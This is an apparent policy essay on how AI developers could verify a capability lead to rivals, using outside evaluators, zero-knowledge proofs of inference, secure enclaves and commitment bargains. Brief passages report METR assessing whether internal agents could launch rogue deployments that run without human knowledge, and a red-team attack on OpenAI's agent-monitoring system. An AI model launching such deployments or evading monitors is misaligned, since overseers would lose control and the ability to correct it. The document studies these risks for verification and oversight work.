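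Each evaluator that A lets in is one more target for thieves. METR's *Update on Security at METR* (2026) describes two near-misses. In March 2026, attackers stole a key to public models from a researcher's server and used credits worth about $600,000 over three weeks. In May, hackers who may have wanted access to frontier models searched METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR had accidentally put outputs from sensitive models in the wrong database, and a bug in one of those systems could have exposed them. METR saw no sign that the hackers found the bug. They seemed to be after money, and a state trying to steal an AI lead would probably try harder.

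Suppose A's secrets would save B six months, and an evaluator has a 5% chance of losing them. Letting in one evaluator then shortens A's lead by an average of 0.3 months. Five evaluators with the same secrets and independent risks would shorten it by an average of about 1.4 months.

Evaluators can also give secrets away in conversation. According to METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026), staff refer to unreleased models by codenames such as "playful-panda". They avoid even confirming that they lack access to a model, because a listener could work out by elimination which models they can access. They may repeat that METR found one company's model better than another's at certain tasks, but they should not remark that a company "has nothing that comes close to this level of capability", except in official communication. A would want an evaluator to make this kind of statement,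 so A would have to arrange for an official one.

Finally, B needs to know whether the details A removed were important. Otherwise B can't tell whether the published evidence supports the verdict without them, or whether A removed evidence against itself.

### Four companies in one report

METR tested this arrangement with four companies in the pilot for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which ran from 16 February to 16 March. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. They also shared private information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast capabilities were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which non-public facts it could disclose, and METR then wrote one public report covering all four.

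METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly could have started small ones but couldn't have made them very hard to stop.

The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR considered an improvement on some earlier arrangements. But they could redact or anonymize any non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned these changes only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. A company could also leave the pilot silently at any time before approving the use of its information.

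METR acknowledged that it was under pressure because it depends on good working relationships with the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that weren't particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety. A reader commented under METR's summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

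An evaluator can protect each company's secrets by publishing only pooled results. Suppose four companies' internal models score 80, 70, 60 and 50 on a test, and the evaluator publishes only the average, 65. The company with 60 can work out that the other three average about 67, but not whether one of them is far ahead. The protection depends on the size of the pool. If only the companies with 80 and 60 took part, each could calculate the other's score from the average of 70.

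For the same reason, a pooled report can't prove that any one company is ahead. The developer that scored 80 is well ahead, but a reader who sees an average of 65 can't tell which company that is. If the evaluator published the top score without a name, the leader would learn that it was leading and the others would learn how far behind they were, but any of the four could tell a government that the 80 was its own.

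An evaluator with access to all four models could instead publish a ranking, if the companies agreed. Saying that A is six months ahead of B also reveals B's position, so B would have to consent too. B is more likely to agree before the tests, while it still thinks it might win. Letting companies withdraw silently would then be a serious flaw, because B could leave as soon as it saw that it was losing, and readers would never know it had taken part.

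### The assessment of Anthropic

METR later studied a single company, Anthropic, in much more depth. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and on 5 November they published their findings as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment.

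The evaluators had access to test scores for unreleased models, measurements of training methods and computing power, internal surveys, and forecasts for a future model. Mowshowitz quotes METR as saying that Anthropic withheld relevant information in a few cases because it considered the information too sensitive.

METR's main measurement used Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index. Scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

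Mowshowitz points out that someone who saw only the public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. The unreleased models made that argument much harder to defend.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. The evidence for AI's share was weaker than the evidence for the acceleration. In informal polls, staff estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast, but Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence. People had answered with little thought, and one person's faster work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

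The 1.9 figure also depends on choices in the analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR thought Anthropic's earlier progress might have been unusually slow, in which case part of the acceleration could be a recovery.

Even a precise figure would measure Anthropic's speed, not its lead over a named rival. Suppose Anthropic was two months behind OpenAI at the old pace of progress. If Anthropic now moves at 1.9 times that pace and OpenAI hasn't sped up, Anthropic will catch up in about 2.2 months (2 ÷ 0.9), but if OpenAI has sped up just as much, it never will. METR's finding is compatible with both cases, and with Anthropic having been ahead all along.

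Acceleration can also shorten a lead. If B would once have needed nine months to close the gap with A, and B now works 1.9 times as fast, it will match A's present capability in 4.7 months.

### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

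Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. But he said the details of what was driving the acceleration were commercially sensitive and might give others a "roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about.

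A single hint about which approach works can save a rival months of research, which is a good reason to withhold some details. Rivals still learned from the redacted version. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR listed three recent unreleased models and the months in which Anthropic finished training them. Rivals also learned that using AI in research seems worthwhile, which could affect how they spend their money.

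Critics object that readers got a verdict they can't check. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of 2. In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but conceded that the true figure might exceed 2. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

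METR said the public report understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) still agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low. Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation and accepted that getting any report required redactions, but he urged Congress to subpoena the full version.

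Brinsa's comparison supports the critics because it shows that a company can give the public a less accurate picture without saying anything plainly false. It also shows why evaluators are useful, since METR could read both versions and report the difference. A company trying to prove a lead would instead be tempted to exaggerate its progress, and an evaluator with the same access could catch that too.

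METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic removed had several plausible readings, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine them. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions disagreements within METR's team. Another competent evaluator might therefore have reached a different verdict from the same files. Letting a second team read the full report would test this, but more people would then know the secrets.

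In October, Anthropic agreed to narrower redaction rights for a separate project. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees now have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. The table compares the rules for the three projects.

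| Project | What the company can remove | What METR can say about it |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot with four companies, February to March 2026 | Any non-public information about itself | That something is missing, if METR considers it highly relevant |
| Assessment of Anthropic, August to October 2026 | Any non-public information | That Anthropic removed material, and whether findings depended on it |
| Team inside Anthropic, announced October 2026 | Narrowly defined categories | What kind of material is missing, and whether METR agrees with its removal |

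The newest rules would suit a developer that wanted to prove a lead. An evaluator doesn't need to know a model's architecture to measure what it can do, and B would find out if the evaluator thought A was hiding something important. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing part of Anthropic's August report, needs the company's approval to publish.

### When employees talk to evaluators

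An evaluator also depends on what employees are willing to tell it. A's staff may know that a score came from an unusually lucky run, or that the model does badly outside the test, and these facts may not be in any file.

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three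 said they feared the company's communications about the firings had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. A developer does need rules about what its staff may share, since a careless remark to an evaluator can leak as much as a careless publication. But employees who are unsure of the rules will probably say less than they are allowed to, and an evaluator may not notice that they are holding back. The firings did not end published work with OpenAI. On 22 October, METR released a study in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents, though the attacks may have taken place before the firings.

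METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues. Clear written rules would also help, especially if the evaluator had a copy and knew which questions employees could not answer.

### Whom a foreign rival would trust

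So far, the developers have mostly chosen their own evaluators. NDTV's account of the October agreement cites experts who think this threatens the evaluators' independence. It also cites an earlier Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared the findings might reveal trade secrets.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed in September 2026, will bring in more outsiders. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before they know what standards to apply. An audit of safety controls also wouldn't show who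 was ahead unless auditors gave several companies' internal models the same tests and had permission to publish the results.

METR is a reasonable evaluator for a dispute between American companies. It has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and none of them pays it. A Chinese developer might object because METR is based in California, receives money from Britain's AI Security Institute, belongs to a consortium run by the American standards agency and has a contract with the European AI Office. These ties don't make its findings wrong, but Chinese officials could reasonably doubt that it would publish a result that embarrassed the United States.

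They would have more reason to doubt an American government institute. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier, while the benchmarks DeepSeek chose implied a gap of about two months. Even if CAISI's tests were better, Beijing would notice that the larger estimate came from its rival's government. Such an institute is more useful when A needs to persuade its own side. A president deciding whether the country can safely slow down would probably trust a government body more than a nonprofit, and could read the full evidence in secret.

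A panel chosen by both sides would have the best chance of convincing B. Suppose A and B each appoint one member, those two choose a third, and the panel publishes only verdicts that all three accept. B's appointee has no reason to exaggerate A's lead. If this cuts the panel's chance of confirming a false lead to 5%, a favourable verdict raises B's confidence that A is ahead from 50% to 95%. B's appointee could block a true verdict, but that would matter less if A mainly wants to persuade B's government, which can ask its own appointee in private.

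But A would have to show its model to somebody working for B. The CIA's infiltration of inspection teams in Iraq suggests that a suspicious state would see this as an opening for spying. A could reduce the danger by letting the panel watch a test without showing it any training code, records or chains of thought. Before the test, the two sides could also agree on a single yes-or-no question, such as whether A's model solves at least twice as many problems as B's. The panel could then leak few secrets, but it would also be less likely to catch A cheating, for example by running a different model from the one it claimed. Checking for that without giving B's appointee more access would require relying on cryptographic proofs or sealed hardware instead of people.

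## Cryptographic proofs and sealed hardware

A zero-knowledge proof convinces somebody that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose A wants to convince a colour-blind inspector that two balls, one red and one green, are different colours. The inspector hides the balls, swaps them or leaves them as they were, and shows them again. A then says whether they changed places. If the balls were the same colour, A could only guess, and would be right half the time. The chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million.

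The exchange has the three properties that define a zero-knowledge proof:

- Completeness: if the statement is true and both sides follow the rules, the proof succeeds. A can see the colours, so A always answers correctly.
- Soundness: if the statement is false, a cheat almost always fails. Here the chance of fooling the inspector is 1/2ⁿ after n rounds.
- Zero knowledge: the inspector learns only that the statement is true. The inspector already knew when the balls had changed places, so A's answers add nothing, and don't even reveal which ball is red.

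For a lead in AI, the statement might be that a model with certain hidden weights solved at least 16 of 20 tasks. Developer B can check such a claim without repeating all the model's arithmetic, which consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers called matrices. Suppose developer A claims that X times Y equals Z, where each matrix has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Repeating the calculation the ordinary way takes a billion small multiplications. Instead, B can pick a random list r of 1,000 numbers and check that

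X(Yr) = Zr

This takes only three million. If B works modulo a prime number near two billion, a wrong Z has at most about a one in two billion chance of passing. Practical systems use more elaborate versions, in which B never sees the matrices. They also derive the random choices from a hash of what A has already committed to, so A can put the whole proof in one file.

### Proving a test score

A company that keeps its weights private can invent its test results. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, proposed attaching zero-knowledge proofs to the results to prevent this. For A and B, it could work as follows:

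1. A publishes a commitment to its weights, much like the hash commitments described earlier. It also commits to the instructions the model will receive and to a limit on how long the model may work.
2. A and B draw 20 fresh tasks at random.
3. A runs the model on the tasks.
4. A computes a proof that the committed weights and instructions produced answers of which at least 16 are correct.
5. B checks the proof using the commitments, the tasks and the answer key.

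A must choose its weights and instructions before it sees the tasks. Otherwise, it could train a model on the answers or write them into the instructions. A also must not choose the random numbers that the model uses to pick its words. If A could try ten sets of random numbers and keep the best, a model that solves a task 40% of the time would have a 99% chance of solving it at least once.

With these precautions, B knows that one committed model produced all the answers and that nobody steered it during the test. If B saw only a published proof of a result such as the Riemann hypothesis, B would have to take both points on trust.

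A could hand over the answers along with the proofs and let B count the correct ones. South and colleagues point out that others could then use the answers to distil the model. They suggest adding a proof that reveals only the score, which takes more computing. Such a proof is fairly easy for multiple-choice questions but much harder for programming tasks, where A would have to prove that a hidden program runs correctly.

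### What 16 correct answers out of 20 would tell B

Suppose B's best model solves 40% of tasks like these. If its results on the tasks are independent, the chance that it would solve at least 16 of 20 is

P = Σ C(20, k) × 0.4ᵏ × 0.6²⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 16 to 20, ≈ 0.0003

That is about 1 in 3,000, so B should accept that A has a better model for this kind of task. If B's model solves 60%, the chance is about 5%, and B could reasonably suspect luck. A larger test would settle the question, because a model that solves 60% of tasks would solve at least 80 of 100 only about once in 60,000 tests.

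These figures assume that A gets one attempt. If A could secretly take 1,000 tests, each with fresh tasks, and show B only the best result, even the 40% model would have a 27% chance of reaching 16 at least once. The tasks also have to differ, since 20 problems that need the same trick provide little more evidence than one.

A similar proof could cover OpenAI's log-perplexity of 0.76. A would commit to its weights, and then someone else would supply newly written text that the model couldn't have trained on.

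### The size of model that A could prove things about

South and colleagues considered their method too slow for frontier models. For a language model with 250,000 parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), one proof took 46 minutes, and each new token needed its own proof.

Later systems are much faster. *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, deals with models the size of OpenAI's old GPT-2. The table adds figures for other systems from Solberg's *Sable* (2026), Song's *FlashProve-Next* (2026), and Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). The times come from different hardware and cover different amounts of text, so they give only a rough idea of progress.

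| System | Largest language model in these results | Proving time | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues, 2024 | 250,000 parameters | 46 minutes per token | Yes |
| zkLLM, 2024 | 13 billion parameters | 13 minutes per inference | Yes |
| zkGPT, 2025 | GPT-2 | 22 seconds | Yes |
| Sable, November 2026 | 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve, November 2026 | 400 billion parameters | About 9 seconds per 1,000 tokens | Yes |

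FlashProve is a research prototype that Anthropic built with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. They tested it on Meta's public Llama 4 Maverick, which uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token. Committing to the weights took 39 minutes. Each proof was about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor could check it in 17 seconds. Anthropic says an earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

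Proving a result still takes far more computation than running the model. FlashProve takes about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary software processing the same text, and Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as its own software for running the model. Proving every reply to a customer would add a heavy computing load, but A needs to prove its lead only occasionally. If a proof costs 50 times as much as the test itself, proving a $1,000 test would cost about $50,000, a small sum for a frontier developer, while proving a $1 million result would cost about $50 million. The method therefore suits demonstrations of what a model can do cheaply, not efforts like OpenAI's 10,000 agents.

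Length is a more serious limit. FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time, and a reasoning model may write many thousands before it answers. Sable can prove a sequence of 16,384 tokens in 398 seconds, so 20 answers of that length would take one GPU about 2.2 hours. But Sable isn't zero-knowledge, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would give away the weights. Twenty proofs are far fewer than that, but they would still show B pieces of A's internal calculations. No system in the table has yet proved long reasoning by a frontier model while keeping its weights hidden.

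Both systems also prove statements about a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, whereas companies normally run models with rounded decimals. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the top choice of FlashProve's whole-number model at every position. This is a serious problem for a customer who wants to know which model wrote a reply, but a developer proving a lead can avoid it by taking the test with the whole-number version. In Solberg's tests of two Qwen3 models, the whole-number versions scored at most 1.7 percentage points lower on standard knowledge and mathematics benchmarks, so the proof would slightly understate A's ability.

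Checking only a sample of the calculations would take less computation, but it could expose some of A's weights or give B weaker evidence. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a 2026 method that commits to a run of a 7-billion-parameter model in about 6 milliseconds, whereas zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove one. The method's proofs include the weights along a path through the network, which A would want to hide. Song's system is designed to hide the weights, but at its default settings a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every answer and still pass. In a test of A's lead, that would let people write nearly half of each answer. Song's stricter setting of 10% makes proving take about 6.6 times as much computation.

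### What B still wouldn't know

Even a perfect proof of the score wouldn't show that A trained the model. A might have stolen it, bought it or distilled it from someone else's model, and might be unable to build the next one. Researchers are working on proofs of training, but *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports results only for models of up to 13 billion parameters. For the largest model, generating the proof for a 512-token challenge took 131 seconds, while developers train frontier models on trillions of tokens.

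The proof also covers only the tasks in the test, so A would need a separate test for each subject in which it claims to lead.

B also can't be sure what the model costs to run. FlashProve makes the model's size and structure public, and B can estimate the cost from these, but the estimate may be far too high. Song describes an attack called Hollow-LLM, in which a developer fills a large model with zeros or other simple patterns so that most of the computation can be skipped. To establish the cost, A would have to let somebody measure the computers running the model.

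The architecture can also leak. It may be an algorithmic secret, and learning it could save B some experiments. *NanoZK* (2026) avoids one source of leakage by making the proof for each part of a model about the same size, whatever the model's dimensions. Song's system goes further and hides much of the architecture, though it still reveals coarse dimensions. Anthropic warns that the time FlashProve takes to produce a proof might reveal something about the weights. B always learns the score, or at least that it was 16 or more, so A should choose the lowest threshold that would convince B.

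Mistakes in the software could also let a false proof through. FlashProve uses Lean to prove that its protocol is sound, and provides a slow verifier written in Lean and a fast one in C++. The two agreed on every test proof, but the fast one has no formal guarantee. B could write its own verifier, but it would still have reason to worry, because a developer that really is far ahead in AI is more likely to have found a flaw that nobody else knows about.

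### Sealed chips

A secure enclave is a sealed part of a chip that runs a program and certifies which program it ran, without showing the data. To make this certificate, called an attestation, the chip computes a hash of the loaded program and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer put in the chip. B can check the signature with a public key from the manufacturer and compare the hash with that of a program it has already inspected.

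A and B could run their test in an enclave. A would send in its encrypted weights, and B would send in its tasks. A program that both had approved would run the model, mark the answers and release only the score. Unlike the zero-knowledge test, this would also hide B's tasks from A, so B could use tasks on subjects it considers sensitive or reuse the same tasks.

Evaluators are exploring this arrangement. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report on a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, describes a talk by Koen van der Veen of OpenMined about confidential audits. These audits don't require the developer to share its model with the auditor or the auditor to share its private tests with the developer. Anthropic has a commercial reason to want the same technology. *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* announces joint research by Anthropic on protecting its weights and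 its users' data.

Enclaves add much less computing overhead than cryptographic proofs. Song cites measurements on one Nvidia chip, which did 2.9% less work in sealed mode when handling 64 requests at once and 15.4% less when handling one. According to the workshop report, however, current enclaves are impractical for large-scale use of the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes of memory. A 20-task test can run slowly, so this limit may matter less for proving a lead than for running a product.

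The bigger problem is trust, because anybody who holds the signing keys can certify a test that never happened. If A is American and uses American chips, a Chinese B has to trust that the manufacturer would refuse to help its own government fake a result. An American B would have the same doubt about Chinese chips. B could pick two of A's chips at random, take one apart and use the other for the test, but that wouldn't reveal whether somebody had copied the keys. Using chips that B made would solve B's problem, but A would then have to put its weights on its rival's hardware.

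The chips are also in A's own building, and enclaves block other software better than they resist a skilled attacker with physical access and plenty of time. Researchers at the workshop discussed sealed enclosures that record tampering, and open designs that both sides could inspect. The report concludes that attestations from inside a data centre controlled by a hostile state are unlikely to be enough on their own. Enclaves are therefore more useful between two American companies, or between a company and its own government, than between the United States and China.

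### Checking a warhead without seeing its design

Nuclear inspectors have a similar difficulty trusting electronics that the other side might have altered. In *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2014), Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a physical method that depends much less on such trust. It lets an inspector confirm that an object is a genuine warhead without learning how the warhead works.

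The inspector first needs a reference item that both sides accept as genuine, such as a warhead from a missile the inspector has picked at random. Neutrons fired through a warhead produce a pattern on the detectors behind it, which would reveal the design. The host prevents this by secretly loading each detector beforehand with the negative of the expected pattern, so that

preloaded count + neutrons that get through = the same total everywhere

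Suppose the agreed total is 1,000, and a genuine warhead lets 300 neutrons through to one detector and 700 to another. The host preloads the detectors with 700 and 300. After the test, both read about 1,000, and the inspector can't tell how many neutrons the warhead let through to each. If a fake lets 450 neutrons through to the first detector, that detector reads 1,150.

The host could try to cheat by preloading detectors to match a fake. To prevent this, the host has to prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspector randomly chooses which to use on the genuine reference warhead and which on the object under test. If the host has matched one set to a fake, there is a 50% chance that the inspector will use it on the genuine warhead, where the counts won't add up. Over five rounds, the inspector would have about a 97% chance of catching this cheat. The detectors can be simple devices in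 which neutrons leave visible bubbles, so the inspector doesn't have to trust a computer to count them.

The method works because one genuine warhead should look like another of the same type. A lead in AI has no such reference item, because B would have to possess a model nine months ahead of its own to compare with A's, and then it would no longer be behind. A could use its own model from last year as a reference, but that would show only how much A had improved. Whether A is ahead depends on B's best model, which B may be as anxious to hide as A is to hide its own.

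### Comparing two secret scores

In 1982 the computer scientist Andrew Yao asked how two millionaires could find out which of them is richer without either revealing how much money they have. This is close to what A and B need. If A's score is a and B's is b, they want to know only whether

a − b ≥ m

where m is a margin they have agreed on. In the 20-problem test described earlier, B was gaining two problems every three months, so a nine-month lead was worth six problems. Suppose that m is 6, A has solved 16 tasks and B has solved 8.

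They could make the comparison with envelopes. A prepares 21, numbered 0 to 20 for B's possible scores. It puts "yes" in each envelope whose number is at least 6 below its own score, and "no" in the rest. A solved 16 tasks, so envelopes 0 to 10 contain "yes". B solved 8, so it privately opens envelope 8, reads "yes", and destroys the others unopened. B now knows that A solved at least 14 tasks, but not A's exact score. If B announces the result, A learns that B solved at most 10. Cryptographers can do the same electronically, with a method that lets B open only one envelope and prevents A from seeing which.

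Yao's puzzle assumes that the millionaires use their true wealth. A weak developer could put "yes" in every envelope. B could open envelope 12 instead of 8 to find out whether A had solved at least 18. Each side must therefore first commit to its score and prove that a committed model earned it on the agreed tasks. The comparison would then accept only those two numbers. Comparing them takes very little computing, so nearly all the computing goes into proving the scores.

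Authentication can stop either side from exaggerating, but it can't make either side enter its best model. B might hold its best model back so that A overestimates its own lead and starts a longer pause than its real lead allows. The two sides should also limit the number of comparisons, because each result narrows down the other's score. With scores from 0 to 20, five comparisons with well-chosen margins would be enough for each side to work out the other's exact score.

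If A only wants to convince B, it doesn't need the comparison. A can publish a proof that it solved at least 16 tasks, and B can test its own models in private. Yao's approach is worth the extra effort when A wants to keep that figure secret from everyone else, or also needs to know how far behind B is before slowing down.

### Who might pay for better tools

Much of this technology is still experimental. The Institute for Progress (IFP) says that by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification. It wants CAISI to lead a consortium with industry that would fund research and give researchers access to hardware. A single rack of advanced AI computers can cost over $3 million, and IFP thinks an ideal cluster for building prototypes might cost tens of millions.

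IFP also proposes philanthropic prizes for well-defined problems, including faster cryptographic proofs about AI workloads. In a larger contest, teams would make mock agreements about how to use their computers and win money by breaking them undetected or by catching other teams' violations. This would be a good test of enclaves, since the contestants would have physical access to the chips. IFP would like DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to pay for complete prototypes and the National Science Foundation to support the underlying science.

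These proposals mainly aim to verify what countries do with their chips, and proving a lead would be a side benefit. Anthropic likewise says that proofs like FlashProve's could "contribute to a toolkit for verifying compliance with AI pacing requirements", as quoted in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026).

A purely American programme could produce excellent tools that China wouldn't trust. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) argues that verification may be a suitable subject for joint research between rivals, although cooperation can expose sensitive information. Its example is devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s the United States was able to share basic designs for these with the Soviet Union because the early versions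 were simple enough to explain without compromising weapons secrets. Brundage recommends trying out verification methods in high-profile pilots, as American and Soviet scientists did for detecting underground nuclear explosions. For a first AI pilot, the United States and China could use a model that is already public, as Anthropic did with FlashProve, so that neither has to risk its best weights to test the method.

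## Disclosure as part of a bargain

Suppose developer B accepts that developer A is nine months ahead, and A offers B a share of its future profits if B stops racing. B might still refuse, because in two years A may be so far ahead that it no longer has a reason to pay. More evidence of A's lead wouldn't ease that concern and might make it worse.

This is Fearon's commitment problem, as distinct from the problem of private information. Evidence can show B how strong A is, but it can't prove what A will want to do in two years. A has to ensure that keeping its promise will still be in its interest, or make the promise impossible to break.

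The two problems can also block each other. A may not want to show its evidence until B promises not to exploit it, and B may not want to promise anything until it sees the evidence.

### Evidence in exchange for a promise

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) proposes a way out of this deadlock. In its model, each player knows something the others don't. Before acting, each player submits a "device", such as a computer program, that determines what the player will do and which other players will learn its secret. The action and the disclosure can both depend on the devices the other players submit. A's device could therefore release A's evidence only if B's device rules out exploiting it, and otherwise reveal nothing and start a race.

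Their example is a country that could avoid a war by letting inspectors confirm that its army is strong. The inspectors would also discover the country's weak point, which its rival could then attack. The country may therefore refuse the inspection and fight, even though it could have proved its strength.

An AI developer can have the same difficulty. Suppose developers A and B are dividing profits of 100, and a race for the whole sum would cost each of them 15. A would have an 80% chance of winning if its lead is long and a 50% chance if it is short. B thinks there is a 25% chance that the lead is long, and makes A a single offer.

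A would accept 35 if its lead is short (50 − 15) but would insist on 65 if its lead is long (80 − 15). If B offers 65, it always keeps 35. If B offers 35, it keeps 65 when the lead is short and gets 5 from a race when the lead is long, for an average of 50. B therefore offers 35, so a long lead results in a race that leaves both sides worse off than some deals would.

A could prove its lead by opening its training records, but B would then learn which of two methods A had used. That knowledge would raise B's payoff by 20 and lower A's by 25. If A has a long lead, the inspection would leave it with a payoff of 40, so it prefers to race.

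Suppose the two devices commit A and B to a deal. A will open its records, and B will not use the method. They will split the profits 75–25 if the lead turns out to be long and 40–60 if it is short.

| | A's payoff with a long lead | A's payoff with a short lead | B's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shows nothing | 65, after a race | 35 | 50 |
| A opens its records without conditions | 40 | 10 | 77.5 |
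| A opens its records under the deal | 75 | 40 | 51.25 |

B does better under the deal than under secrecy, and so does A, whether its lead is long or short. The deal requires both A's evidence and B's promise. If A didn't have to prove its lead, it would claim a long one even when it had a short one, and without B's promise, A would keep its records closed.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can sustain any efficient outcome in which each player expects at least as much as it could get if the others punished it. An outcome is efficient if no player can do better without making another worse off. Many outcomes meet both conditions, so A and B could still disagree about which to choose.

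There is also a risk of going round in circles, since A's decision depends on B's, which depends on A's. Devices can avoid this by recognising only the exact devices the players have agreed on. DiGiovanni and Clifton also describe more flexible programs that simulate one another. With a small probability ε, a program cooperates without checking, which stops the simulations from going on forever. A cheat can exploit this, but if u is the largest payoff in the game, it can gain at most

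u × (1/(1 − ε)² − 1)

With u = 100 and ε = 1%, that is about 2.

### If A can fake its evidence or B can break its promise

If A could pass off a short lead as a long one more than about 5% of the time, B would do better without the deal above. A split more generous to B could keep the deal worthwhile for B despite more cheating, but B would have to know roughly how often A could cheat.

B's promise is also hard to enforce, because B can't forget a method it has seen. If B has a 50% chance of getting caught, it will be tempted to use the method unless the penalty is above 40. A court might impose that penalty on a company, but no court could reliably impose it on China or the United States. A zero-knowledge proof would avoid the problem by keeping the method hidden, but B would still need to know what A planned to do with its lead.

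DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that AI agents could put copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies would read each other's full code. The box would release only what the agents' devices had agreed to disclose. It would work much like the sealed chips described earlier, and would raise the same question of who built it. DiGiovanni and Clifton accept that today's institutions and AI systems can't be transparent enough, or make firm enough commitments, for such bargains, and offer the model as an ideal to work towards.

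### Sharing technology in return for restraint

Some bargains need no outside enforcement because both sides keep a reason to honour them. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager model a bargain in which a laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civil nuclear technology and checks that they aren't diverting it to weapons. Stafford and Trager find that when the rewards for being first are high, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small.

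Some invented numbers show why. Suppose being first is worth 100. B's research would also give B useful products worth 5, whether it won or lost, but would cause accidents that harm A by 10. If B stays out of the race, A will share technology that is worth 35 to B, and A will lose an advantage worth 25 by sharing it.

| Gap | B's chance of winning a race | B's payoff: race or deal | A's payoff: race or deal | Result |
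|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 40% | 45 or 35 | 50 or 75 | B prefers to race |
| 9 months | 25% | 30 or 35 | 65 or 75 | Both prefer the deal |
| 18 months | 10% | 15 or 35 | 80 or 75 | A prefers not to share |

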